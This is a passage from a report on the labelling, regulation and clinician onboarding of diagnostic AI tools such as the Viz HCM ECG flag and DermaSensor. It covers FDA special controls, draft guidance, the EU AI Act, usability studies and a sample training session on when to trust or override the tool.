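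Instructions for these tools should include a short template that asks for age, pregnancy, medication, allergies, when the symptoms began and which findings are absent. Users can also rephrase an important question and ask it again in a new conversation. If the advice changes, they have a good reason not to rely on it, but unchanged advice is weaker evidence that it is right, because the model may repeat its mistake.

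### Warnings, automatic checks and monitoring

A warning is useful only if the clinician can recognise the problem at the time and do something about it. Judged by that standard, the causes fall to different people:

| Problem | Can the clinician see it? | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded body site, implanted pacemaker | Yes | Warning |
| Swapped or missing leads | Yes, on the tracing | Automatic check, then a repeat ECG |
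| Blood count not yet back | Yes, but it is easy to overlook | Software withholds the score |
| Clinicians' orders among the inputs | Only with a list of inputs | List of inputs; testing on scores from before the first order |
| Facts missing from a question | Yes | Template |
| Lower sensitivity in one sex or hospital | No | Subgroup figures; local testing |
| Shortcut | Rarely | Manufacturer's tests with altered images; local testing |
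| Gradual change over time | No | Monitoring by the hospital |

When software can detect a problem, manufacturers should use an automatic check instead of a warning. Each of the 15 swapped recordings in Chennai was the kind of mistake that people make when they are busy, which is also when they are least likely to remember a warning. The home ECG system in *Practical intelligent diagnostic algorithm for wearable 12-lead ECG* (2023) already uses a separate model to find reversed leads and poor contact before it analyses the recording. Software could likewise refuse an ECG from an untested machine or a patient below the approved age.

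Each time such a check rejects an input, a patient is left without a result. The hospital needs a plan for these patients, as it does for patients whose retinal photographs can't be graded, and it should count the rejections. A check that rejects one recording in five may improve the tool's accuracy figures more than it helps patients.

No single clinician sees enough patients to detect a silent problem. Suppose a hospital suspects that Viz HCM's local sensitivity is 57.5%, as it was in Salem, rather than the overall 68.4%. The hospital would need about 150 patients with confirmed HCM to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large referral centre can find that many in its records, but a small hospital would need years to collect them, so it should pool its data with other hospitals.

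Counting flags is much faster because nobody has to establish a diagnosis, but it detects only some problems. At a prevalence of 0.2%, Viz HCM should flag about 100 of every 10,000 patients. If the false alarm rate doubled, the hospital would see about 86 extra flags and notice quickly. If sensitivity fell from 68.4% to 57.5%, it would see about two fewer flags, too small a change to distinguish from chance. To find missed cases, the hospital has to take patients diagnosed with HCM by another route, run the tool on their earlier ECGs, and count how many it failed to flag.

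## What instructions for use must say and what they do say

US law requires some of the warnings discussed above. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) quotes the general rule that a prescription device's labelling must enable a licensed practitioner to use it safely and for its intended purpose. The rule leaves the details open, and for many AI tools the FDA sets them through *special controls*. These are binding conditions on a particular type of device in class II, the middle of the agency's three regulatory classes.

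### Seven items for ECG notification software

When the FDA authorised Viz HCM, it created a new device type called "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software" (21 CFR 870.2380). The labelling of every device of this type must include:

1. a summary of the test methods, hardware, patients and results, with demographics and subgroup analyses for the training and test data, and the minimum performance to expect
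2. the device's limitations, and any subpopulations in which it may not perform as expected
3. a warning not to rule out follow-up because the device found nothing
4. a statement that the output should not replace a full clinical evaluation and may not be enough on its own to justify further testing
5. warnings about recording conditions that may affect the result
6. guidance on interpreting the output and on typical follow-up testing
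7. the type of sensor data used and the compatible recording equipment.

The list covers what a flag means, what to do next and when to doubt the tool, but a manufacturer could comply with it and still leave users confused. For example, the FDA defines these devices as "the basis for further testing", yet item 4 warns that the output may not be a sufficient basis for further testing. The two statements are compatible if, as in the FDA's workflow for Viz HCM, the clinician responds to a flag by first assessing the patient and then deciding whether to order an echocardiogram. A label that only repeats the required warning would leave the clinician unsure whether to order one.

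The list also has gaps. The manufacturer must give results for the measures it tested, and the FDA offers sensitivity, specificity and predictive values as examples. No item specifically requires the PPV or the prevalence it depends on, and none requires the operating threshold or a warning against counting the same ECG signs twice. The manufacturer must explain to the FDA how it decided which patients in the training and test data had the disease, but the labelling items do not specifically mention the training diagnoses.

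The FDA's public summary for Viz HCM shows how loosely a manufacturer can meet the demographic requirement. It reproduces a table from the labelling that breaks down the 3,196 test patients by race and ethnicity. For the 301,106 training patients, the table lists four countries (the United States, Israel, Germany and Brazil) as "representing different races". A clinician can't tell from this how many Black patients were in the training data. The table is more useful on age and HCM prevalence. About 24% of the training patients were under 40, compared with 16% of the test patients, and 1.5% of the training patients had HCM, compared with 9% of the test patients.

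Some of the subgroup results are also easy to misread. The tool flagged all seven Hispanic patients with HCM, and the summary reports a sensitivity of 100% with a confidence interval of 59.6% to 105.0%. Sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, so only the lower limit is informative. The test included no American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients with HCM, so it provided no evidence about sensitivity in these groups. The summary shows a dash for their sensitivity, where "not tested" would be much clearer, and reports a specificity of 100% based on three people in total.

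### The March 2026 order on skin-lesion devices

A newer FDA order, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices*, deals directly with untested groups. It was published in the Federal Register and took effect on 24 April 2026. It moves skin-lesion devices that use light or measure electrical impedance from class III, where each product needs full premarket approval, to class II. The order covers devices for physicians trained in diagnosing and managing skin cancer, so it does not apply to DermaSensor.

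Labelling for skin-lesion devices must describe the patients whose data the manufacturer used to develop or train the algorithm. It must also identify subpopulations in which the device may not perform as expected *or has not been validated*. The ECG rule omits the italicized words, so a manufacturer with no HCM cases from some group could argue that it has no reason to expect poor performance there and leave the group out of its list of limitations. The skin-lesion rule would require the manufacturer to disclose the gap.

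The FDA added these requirements after an advisory panel met in July 2022. Most of the panel thought the agency needed more information about how the devices perform in real use before it could set special controls, and some members opposed the reclassification. The FDA disagreed but accepted several of their points. For example, it agreed that inadequate user training is a risk, but it includes this under the risks of false results and improper use instead of listing it separately.

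The panel also worried that performance would drift over time. The FDA replied that the two existing products, MelaFind and Nevisense, have fixed algorithms, and that a manufacturer who significantly changes an algorithm will need a new clearance. This addresses changes to the software but not changes in patients or clinical practice. The requirement for post-market surveillance data is a better answer, although the FDA can waive it if the premarket evidence is strong enough.

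The order also requires a device to have a sensitivity above 90% for lesions with high metastatic potential, unless the manufacturer can justify an alternative on clinical grounds. A warning cannot substitute for meeting this requirement. DermaSensor's sensitivity for melanoma, 24 of 29 (83%), would fall short.

### The draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

Special controls apply to one type of device at a time. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers AI-enabled devices in general, but only as recommendations. Much of its labelling advice overlaps with the seven ECG items. The main additions are:

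- a statement that the device uses AI, and an explanation of how
- what the output means, how to use it, and how far the device automates the task
- how the developers established the diagnoses in the training and test data
- performance at each operating threshold, and how users can tell which threshold is in use
- any tools for monitoring performance, if safe use depends on the user doing so
- limitations too minor for a formal warning, such as having few training patients with a rare form of the disease.

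The FDA also suggests reporting predictive values and likelihood ratios, with confidence intervals. Showing the threshold in use matters because users can change it, as researchers did in the five-system study of Viz HCM. A clinician who had learned the figures for the old threshold would then misjudge the output.

Some of the draft's advice concerns details that people rarely think to check. For example, a hospital and a manufacturer may both have a "sex" field, but one may record sex at birth and the other what the patient reports. For software that rejects poor recordings, the FDA recommends reporting how many cases are rejected and recalculating accuracy as if the model had got all of them wrong, because they may be the difficult ones.

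#### Presentation and testing

In the draft, the FDA treats the instructions as part of the *user interface*, along with training, alerts and everything on the screen. It advises manufacturers to provide each piece of information when the user needs it. If an ECG tool excludes patients with pacemakers, that exclusion should therefore appear next to the result, since few clinicians will open a manual at that moment.

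The FDA also warns that telling users about a significant clinical risk, including poor performance in a subpopulation, may not be enough to control that risk. For example, a doctor who knows that Viz HCM is less sensitive in women can be more cautious about a woman with symptoms, but the warning doesn't help the doctor identify affected women who have no symptoms. Explanatory displays can also mislead users, and the FDA wants manufacturers to test them.

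The FDA also makes a weaker argument in the draft, that suitable information about a device has more than doubled people's willingness to use it. Willingness is a form of trust, and more trust is an improvement only if the tool is trustworthy.

In its section on usability, the FDA considers AI devices prone to errors of interpretation, particularly when users have little training in reading model outputs, a decision is urgent, updates change the model, or the model has no evident biological mechanism. The last condition applies to correlation-based tools in general. A manufacturer that relies on information to control a risk should therefore show that users can find, understand and apply that information in real clinical decisions. If it relies on training to control the risk, it may need to test the training too.

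#### Model cards

A *model card* is a short, structured summary of a model. The FDA's suggested format covers the device and its version, intended use, performance and limitations, risks, and development data. The agency recommends expandable sections for on-screen cards because research found that they make the cards easier to digest. Manufacturers don't have to use a model card or follow this format.

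The draft includes a worked example, an invented ECG tool that screens for "Disease X". It shows how easily a summary can mislead. A comparison table gives the tool a sensitivity of 87%, a specificity of 83% and a PPV of 56%, without stating the prevalence. Rearranging Bayes' rule recovers it:

$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{0.56 \times 0.17}{0.56 \times 0.17 + 0.44 \times 0.87} \approx 0.20$$

So about one patient in five had Disease X. If the prevalence were 1 in 500, as the FDA assumes for HCM, the PPV would be about 1%.

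The positive output is worded worse, beginning with "Presence of Disease X" before advising further evaluation to establish a diagnosis. Even at the example's own PPV, that opening would be false for 44% of flagged patients. The example does define its label as a left ventricular wall at least 15 mm thick on an echocardiogram, so a clinician can infer that the tool looks for a thick heart wall, whatever the cause.

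#### Status in December 2026

The guidance still appears to be a draft. The FDA had put the final version on its fiscal 2026 B-list, which covers documents it publishes if resources permit. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that on 1 October 2026 the agency moved the guidance up to its top priorities for the next 12 months. The agency also plans to draft advice on generative AI, which includes language models.

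The final text may ask for less. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the two main US device industry associations want a more tailored approach because they think the draft focuses on complex AI devices and neglects simpler ones. This criticism is fair for a device like Viz HCM, which reads one standard input and gives one kind of flag, so its users don't need a long account of its architecture. But even for a simple output, the instructions still need to give a threshold, a prevalence and a description of the label.

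### Software that escapes device regulation

Some clinical software is not legally a medical device, so the FDA doesn't review it before sale. The agency explains where the boundary lies in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that it issued on 29 January to replace a version published three weeks earlier. Under a 2016 law, software for health professionals escapes regulation if it meets four criteria:

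1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an ECG.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision and does not direct it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Viz HCM and DermaSensor fail the first criterion and remain devices. A sepsis alarm also remains a device, though for different reasons. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained in the FDA webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that such an alarm provides a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision.

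A tool's regulatory status can depend on how far ahead it predicts. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test, if it otherwise meets the criteria. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it as a device.

#### What these tools should disclose

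The FDA recommends that a tool seeking to meet the fourth criterion provide four kinds of information, in the software or its labelling:

- its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they must have
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated it, including which patients the data came from and any groups with untested or highly variable performance
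- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs.

The last of these would help users more than most labelling does, because it warns them about problems with the specific patient's score, such as a missing test result. The FDA also advises developers to put the information that matters most for the decision first and leave further detail for those who want it.

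A complex correlation-based model can satisfy much of this list without really meeting the criterion behind it. A doctor can learn where the training data came from, how accurate the model was and which inputs it used, and still not know why it gave a particular patient a high score. The FDA accepts in its draft on AI-enabled devices that users of deep neural networks may be unable to verify a recommendation easily and independently. Yet software escapes regulation only if its users can review its recommendations independently. A guideline checker, which can show the rule and the patient data that triggered it, meets that condition much more convincingly than a neural network.

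The guidance also keeps under FDA oversight any software that bases a specific diagnostic recommendation on information that nobody can verify as coming from well-understood, accepted sources. A developer who trained a language model on vast amounts of unsorted text may struggle to show that its diagnoses rest on such sources.

#### The dispute over automation bias

Two law-firm articles on Mondaq disagree about what the January guidance changed. *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA removed its discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions, and so widened how unregulated software can be used. *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) reports that time-critical use moved from the third criterion to the fourth.

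The guidance supports the second account. The FDA no longer applies these factors under the third criterion, but under the fourth it still defines automation bias and considers the level of automation and the urgency of the decision. It explains that urgency worsens automation bias by leaving users too little time to consider other information. Faruq and Deoras confirmed in March that time-critical use still counts under the fourth criterion. A developer who relied only on the first article could wrongly conclude that an urgent alert no longer raises a regulatory problem.

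The guidance relaxed other requirements. The FDA now refrains from enforcing device rules on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) finds no express change in the approach to AI. It also reports that the FDA's commissioner planned to eliminate at least half of the agency's guidance on software and digital health, so the current recommendations may not last.

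### European rules and US health-record rules

The European Union's AI Act (2024) places duties on hospitals as well as manufacturers. It classes AI software as high-risk if the software is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Article 13 requires instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and input data, and that help users interpret the output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or override an output. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

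The Act's general duty of AI literacy, which covers staff who use AI systems, applied from 2 February 2025. Its high-risk duties for medical devices were originally due to start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to as late as 2 August 2028 and replacing the literacy duty on organisations with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage literacy. Manufacturers and hospitals should take the dates from the current consolidated text, since the timetable has been under revision.

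In the United States, a separate rule covers predictive tools built into electronic health records, some of which the FDA does not review. Since January 2025, the federal certification programme for record systems has required developers to show users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply. These include its intended use, its inputs, uses to avoid and the results of any external validation. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these rules, which it called "model card" requirements. A hospital can protect itself against such a change by requiring the same disclosures in its purchasing contracts.

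### What public summaries disclose

Manufacturers have often published much less than these rules and recommendations call for. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the FDA's public documents for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% did not report their age. Only 46.1% gave detailed results from a performance study.

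These figures describe public documents and may understate what users receive, because a manufacturer can put information in the labelling that it leaves out of the summary. For example, the Viz HCM summary refers readers to the labelling for the complete list of warnings. But a hospital choosing between tools often has only the public documents to compare. Viz HCM's summary is unusually informative compared with those for the 692 devices, although it reports impossible confidence intervals.

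### The Viz HCM usability study

Even complete instructions don't help if users misunderstand or ignore them. The FDA requires manufacturers of ECG notification software to assess the risk that users will misinterpret the output. It also lists overreliance on the output as a risk to health, and names only this assessment and the labelling as safeguards against it.

The manufacturer of Viz HCM observed 16 representative clinical users in two scenarios. All 16 understood the intended use, what the flag meant, and that they should not rely on the device to make a diagnosis. Fifteen acknowledged the flag during the session and reviewed the ECG. The FDA concluded that users could understand the labelling and use the product as intended.

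The study supports the claim about understanding, as far as a sample of 16 can. If one in six users misunderstood the flag, a sample that size would still include none of them about 5% of the time. The result for acknowledging the flag is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to almost 100%. The FDA reports no use errors, so it evidently did not count the one participant's failure to acknowledge the flag as a use error.

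The study provides almost no evidence about overreliance. People can know that a flag is not a diagnosis and still let it influence how they read a borderline scan. The summary doesn't mention any scenario with a wrong output, so we can't tell whether participants would have overridden one. An observed session also can't show whether clinicians read the instructions at work, where nobody is watching and a patient is waiting.

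A behavioural test would compare the decisions of clinicians who see correct and incorrect flags with those of clinicians who see the same cases without flags. This would need far more data than a test with sixteen people, which can reveal a confusing screen but can't establish that a tool is safe from automation bias. If clinicians wrongly diagnosed HCM in 10% of healthy patients without a flag and in 20% with a false one, researchers would need about 200 independent readings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

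### A specimen instruction for an ECG flag

The sample page below uses the published figures for Viz HCM but is not the manufacturer's text. "Item" refers to the seven labelling items for ECG notification software, which are binding for tools of this type. "Draft" refers to the FDA's 2025 recommendations. The first four lines should also appear on the screen beside the result, and a manufacturer should test the whole page on users who are shown some wrong flags.

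| Text for the clinician | Requirement or recommendation |
|---|---|
| This software uses AI to look for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM) in 12-lead ECGs. It matches patterns from past ECGs and does not know what caused them. | Item 7 (type of data); draft (use of AI) |
| A flag means that this ECG resembles those of patients diagnosed with HCM. It is not a diagnosis. If 1 in 500 of the patients tested has HCM, about 1 in 7 flagged patients has it. | Items 4 and 6; no item requires the prevalence |
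| After a flag, check the records for a known diagnosis or another cause. Take a cardiac and family history and examine the patient. Then decide on imaging, usually an echocardiogram. | Items 4 and 6 |
| If there is no flag, the patient may still have HCM. The tool missed nearly a third of cases in testing. Investigate symptoms or a family history as usual. | Item 3 |
| Do not use the tool for patients under 18 or patients with an implanted pacemaker. | Items 1 and 2 |
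| Look at the tracing first. If leads are swapped or missing, repeat the ECG and disregard the first result. | Item 5 |
| Use only these ECG machines: [list]. | Items 1 and 7 |
| In 3,196 patients at three Massachusetts hospitals, sensitivity was 68% (95% confidence interval 63% to 74%) and specificity was 99%. Minimum performance to expect: [manufacturer's figures]. Full patient and subgroup data: [link]. | Item 1 |
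| The tool found 61% of cases in women and 75% in men. The test included no American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients with HCM. | Items 1 and 2; the second sentence follows the 2026 wording for skin devices |
| Signs of thickened heart muscle on the same ECG add little to the flag. Family history is separate evidence. | No specific requirement |
| Threshold in use at this hospital: [score]. Software version and date of last change: [details]. | Draft (operating points and model card) |
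| If your assessment contradicts the output, follow your assessment and record why. Report any sudden rise or fall in the number of flags to [contact]. | EU AI Act, Article 14 (overriding an output); draft (monitoring) |

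## How onboarding is designed and delivered

Clinicians can understand a tool's instructions and still not know what to do with a particular flag. Onboarding lets them practise using the tool, ideally before a patient's care depends on it. Designers of onboarding have mostly started by asking clinicians what they want to know.

### What clinicians ask for

*Hello AI* (2019), a Google study, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know beforehand what the model was good and bad at, what its developers had optimised it for, and whose medical judgement it reflected. They compared this to knowing a colleague's standards when asking for a second opinion.

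The team then built training materials around these requests. Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, sort them under four headings:

- capabilities and limitations, including performance on cases that people find hard
- functionality, such as whether the model has access to the patient's history
- medical point of view, meaning who supplied the diagnoses in the training data and whether the model tends to grade cancers too high or too low
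- design objective, such as whether the developers favoured sensitivity or specificity.

The developers could not answer all of this at first. For example, pathologists asked how the model handled crushed tissue, but nobody had labelled the images for it. Different engineers knew about different strange errors the model made, such as calling half of a single gland cancerous and the other half healthy. When the team asked an engineer on another project what a model's inputs were, the engineer said "images and metadata". A better question was "What inputs does it not take in that a doctor would normally consider?" Hospitals could ask manufacturers the same question.

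*Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) reports interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Both groups wanted clinicians to be able to compare a patient with the training population and to know whom the developers had left out of it. Clinicians also asked how many patients the developers had used, which they took as a sign of reliability. The number of patients is a weak sign, since Viz HCM was trained on more than 300,000 and still missed nearly a third of cases in the FDA test. Clinicians found the area under the curve hard to apply and wanted to know when a result was good enough to base a treatment decision on.

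The two groups differed over how to enforce a tool's limits. The experts thought it safest for software to refuse to run for patients outside its scope, or at least to show a pop-up. Clinicians were divided. Some wanted to judge for themselves whether a patient was within scope, and others expected people to tire of pop-ups or not read them. One clinician argued that some 72-year-olds function better than their age suggests. That is a good reason to make an exception to a treatment's age limit, but a weaker reason to make one for a model that uses age as an input, because the model receives the number 72 however fit the patient is.

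The experts admitted that developers can't write the warnings alone, because they often lack the clinical background to judge which limits are critical. The experts also expected practice sessions to reveal some of the ways people misuse a tool.

These clinicians all worked in specialist centres, and many described themselves as intrigued by AI, so doctors in a busy general practice may want something shorter. What clinicians request may also differ from what helps them. Cai and colleagues found that detailed performance graphs did not give pathologists a usable strategy, partly because the pathologists did not know their own weak spots. The most useful item was a single rule that pathologists who are unsure between the lowest cancer grade and the next one up should consider the model's suggestion carefully when it predicts the lowest. The rule came from comparing the model with general pathologists,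 and it starts from the user's own first impression.

Twenty pathologists studied the materials as a slide deck and received a short summary in each of the eight weeks of the study. Of the 17 who completed a survey afterwards, nine mentioned the rule. With the model's help, those nine graded 78% of cases correctly, and the other eight graded 72% correctly. Without it, the figures were 71% and 69%. The model's help thus raised accuracy by about seven points for those who recalled the rule and three for those who didn't. Cai and colleagues made this comparison after the fact, and people who remember their training may simply be more careful. Still, the difference is a reason to build a session around a few rules instead of a set of metrics.

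### A tutorial on data, purpose and limits

The most direct way to meet these requests is to explain the tool. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*, wrote a tutorial for a system that assesses the movements of people recovering from a stroke, and tried it on 12 health professionals and four students. It has three parts:

1. **Purpose.** Therapists judge whether a patient completes a movement, moves smoothly, and avoids compensating with the shoulder or trunk. The system makes the same three judgements from the positions of the patient's joints.
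2. **Data and accuracy.** The developers recorded 300 exercises by 15 stroke survivors, and one therapist labelled them. The model's F1 scores were between 77% and 82%, which Lee and colleagues describe as comparable to a second therapist.
3. **Explanations of outputs.** The system can show which measurements mattered most, what change would reverse an output, and which past cases were similar. As a warning, the tutorial includes an image model that identified a husky by the snow around it.

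The second part gives users reasons to be cautious, if they notice them. The 300 exercises came from only 15 people, so the data are more limited than they may seem, and the labels reflect one therapist's opinion.

Partway through, after an explanation of how the model works, participants looked at a new patient's measurements and guessed the three outputs. Three people got all three right, nine got two, two got one and two got none. In total, 29 of 48 guesses were correct, when tossing a coin would average 24. Lee and colleagues conclude that participants understood the general idea, but the result is not clear evidence that they could predict what the tool would do. Experience with technology did not help. One therapist who scored 6.2 out of 7 for it got every output wrong, while another who scored 3.2 got them all right. Hospitals should therefore not exempt staff from training on the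 grounds that they are good with computers.

Participants struggled to say how accurate the tool would need to be. They asked for a benchmark, such as how often two therapists agree. They also asked for a trial period with the tool, because they learn to trust colleagues by working with them. Some also wanted regular audits after onboarding, including checks that therapists were using the system correctly.

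### Practice on selected cases

Users learn slowly from a trial period if the informative cases are rare. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, therefore select the cases in advance. They assume that a user starts with some habit about when to rely on the AI. They also assume that, after seeing an example with feedback, the user applies its lesson to similar cases and keeps the old habit for all others.

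For each case $i$ in a set with known answers, the right decision is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (rely on the AI)} & \text{if the user's expected error} \ge \text{the AI's expected error} \\ 0 \text{ (decide alone)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An algorithm then builds the lesson plan one example at a time. At each step it adds the example and surrounding region of similar cases that most reduce the combined errors of the user and the AI. If every case in a region calls for the same decision, the plan achieves at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the error reduction of the best plan of the same length. This guarantee holds only if learners generalise exactly as the researchers assume.

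Each lesson has four stages:

1. The user answers a question or lets the AI answer it.
2. The user sees the correct answer, the AI's answer, and whether relying on the AI was the right choice.
3. The user sees two contrasting cases that mark the limits of the region, with words typical of the cases in it.
4. The user writes down a rule for when to rely on the AI, which stays on the screen for later questions.

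The researchers tested this on 150 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Even so, only 25 of the 50 people taught by this method wrote down the correct lessons. Some lessons were too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when the AI was good only at musicians.

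The taught group scored 58.2 on the test, against 57.6 for an untaught group. This difference probably understates the benefit of teaching, because only the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Within the taught group, those who had drawn the right lessons scored 62.8 and the rest scored 53.5, though more able workers may be better at both learning rules and answering questions.

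Clinical tools rarely fail in patterns as clear as this simulated AI's, so some clinicians will probably learn the wrong rule from a session. The fourth stage is worth copying because a trainer who reads the written rules can find and correct the mistaken ones.

### Rules learned from users' mistakes

The next version of the method gives users the rule instead of asking them to work it out. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, generate the rules automatically:

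1. **Record habits.** People do the task alone and then with the AI, and the software records when they use the AI's answer.
2. **Mark the better choice.** For each case, the researchers compare the person's error with the AI's.
3. **Find groups of cases.** Software places similar cases close together and searches for groups in which one instruction, "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would most improve on people's habits.
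4. **Describe each group.** A language model writes a description from examples inside and outside the group. The software then finds cases outside the group that fit the description, and cases inside it that don't, and the language model revises its wording.
5. **Drill the users.** Each user tries a case from the group and learns whether they and the AI were right. They then see the description, the instruction, and how accurate people and the AI are on such cases. Lessons they got wrong come back in a second round.

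In the third step, the software looks for a group $N$ with a large gain:

$$G(N) = \sum_{i \in N} \left[ \text{error from habit}_i - \text{error from the rule}_i \right]$$

It rejects groups that are too small, too large or too mixed to teach. The fourth step matters because the first description is often too loose. For example, one group contained night-time images of empty highways, but its first description didn't say the roads were empty. The software then found a busy city street that resembled the description, so the language model added that the highway was "clear and uncongested".

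In the main experiment, crowd workers did a non-medical task: they decided whether blurred photographs taken from cars contained a traffic light. Each condition had 50 people, who each judged 20 images. Workers using the AI were right 77.2% of the time without the drills and 82.6% after doing them. The gain is 5.4 percentage points, though the paper's introduction gives it as 5.2.

Community Jameel's *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* describes the work as a "customised radiology onboarding system" that teaches clinicians. Radiology is a possible application, but the gain of about 5% is not a clinical result, because the study used no medical images and did not recruit participants as clinicians.

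It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the learned rules. Another group practised with feedback on cases chosen by an older method, without the descriptions, and reached 80.4%. The 2.2-point gap could easily be due to chance in groups of this size, though Mozannar and colleagues (2023) interpret it as a sign that the rules helped. In a second task, multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, the drills made no difference (74.4% with them, 75.0% without). The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5's written explanations already showed when it was unsure.

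When the traffic-light software also showed its instructions during the test, people who had done the drills used the AI's answer for 66.5% of images, up from 25.5%. But their accuracy was 79.9%, no better than without the instructions.

To use this method, a hospital would need many cases with known diagnoses that its clinicians had judged both with and without the tool. That is feasible for stored X-rays or skin images. For a rare disease such as HCM, it is easier to write a few rules by hand from the published subgroup figures. Because Viz HCM misses more cases in women, one rule could be "If a woman has symptoms and the tool doesn't flag her, investigate as usual."

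### A session for Viz HCM

The session below combines the three methods. Participants read the one-page instructions first, and a cardiologist leads the discussion. The patients are invented.

| Part | Minutes | Task | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive value | 10 | Estimate the chance of HCM in an ordinary flagged patient, then in one whose family history already puts it at 10% | About 1 in 7 for the first. For the second, about 90% after a flag and 3% without one |
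| Bad input | 5 | Interpret a flagged ECG with every wave in lead I upside down | Disregard the flag, correct the arm electrodes and repeat the ECG |
| Wrong outputs | 15 | (a) No flag for a woman of 35 who fainted while running and whose father died suddenly at 40. (b) A flag for a man of 68 with long-standing high blood pressure and a thickened heart wall on his scan | (a) Order an echocardiogram anyway. (b) Do not diagnose HCM until someone has considered whether blood pressure explains the thickening |
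| Follow-up | 5 | A flag arrives for a patient without symptoms after the doctor who ordered the ECG has gone off duty | A named colleague checks the records, contacts the patient and decides on a scan |
| Competence check | 10 | Decide on eight new cases alone | See below |

In the first exercise, participants should write down the chance of HCM both before and after the flag. Overestimates of the starting probability caused most of the error in the American survey of practitioners described earlier, and a trainer who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the starting estimate was the problem. The 90% and 3% figures hold only if the tool is as accurate in relatives of patients with HCM as in everyone else.

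In cases where the tool is wrong, participants should commit to a decision before they see its output, then get feedback and write a rule. The trainer should mix in cases where the tool is right, because people who see only errors may learn to reject every output. Most flags are false, but nobody knows which ones when they arrive, so a clinician who investigates a false flag has done nothing wrong unless they keep believing it after finding a better explanation.

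The follow-up case partly tests whether the hospital has made someone responsible for flags that no one reviews. In the five-system study of Viz HCM, clinicians never reviewed about three in ten flags. If participants can't name the responsible person, the hospital has to decide who it is before launch.

The competence check should contain four cases where the tool's output is correct and the clinician should follow it, and four where it is wrong and they should override it, with a separate score for each set. Someone who always follows the tool would get 50% on this test, but 75% on one with six correct outputs and two wrong ones. A reasonable pass mark is three out of four on correct outputs and four out of four on wrong ones. Someone who catches wrong outputs only half the time would have a 6% chance of catching all four. Anyone who fails should repeat the type of case they missed and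 then try new ones. Passing shows that a clinician can do this in a quiet room, which is easier than doing it on a busy ward.

#### Who should attend, and for how long

The session takes 45 minutes. That length is a judgement, not a research finding, but crowd workers in the 2021 study by Mozannar and colleagues completed nine lessons and 15 test questions in about 20 minutes.

Not everyone needs all of it. Viz HCM flags about 1% of ordinary patients, so a doctor who orders 100 ECGs a year will see about one flag a year and will have forgotten most of the session by then. It makes more sense to send flags to a small team and give that team the full session. Doctors who only order ECGs need ten minutes on what the absence of a flag leaves open, and the technicians who record them need the part on bad inputs. Temporary staff should do their part before their first shift. (European hospitals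 also have legal duties concerning staff competence.)

DermaSensor's brochure for doctors, *Skin Cancer Evaluation. Simplified*, promises "No training seminars or courses needed, just minutes of reading" the instructions. This is plausible for operating the device, a handheld scanner that takes five recordings in seconds. Interpreting the result is harder, because a user has to know that an "Investigate Further" result barely changes the odds of cancer, that a score of 2 still counts as positive, and that nobody has tested the device on the soles of the feet.

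The brochure would make a good exercise. It lists the sensitivity as 96% and states that the device correctly classified 21% to 33% of benign lesions that physicians had biopsied. Readers have to subtract to learn that the device gave a positive output for the other 67% to 79%. A 20-minute session could cover this calculation, a low positive score, and a "Monitor" result for a suspicious dark lesion on a patient with dark skin.

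### Checking local accuracy

The figures in the session come from other hospitals, so a hospital should replace them with its own as soon as it can. If it reviews its first 200 flags in patients without an earlier diagnosis and finds 16 cases of HCM, the tool's positive predictive value there is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 13%, which is precise enough for the exercise. At a flag rate of 1%, however, the hospital would need about 20,000 patients to get 200 flags.

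Running the tool on stored ECGs gives an answer sooner. Another option is a *shadow mode*, in which the tool analyses current patients but nobody sees the outputs. This gives a clean comparison, but clinicians could miss a warning that would have helped a patient. At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit in which hidden alerts had recommended closer examination of the heart and lungs.

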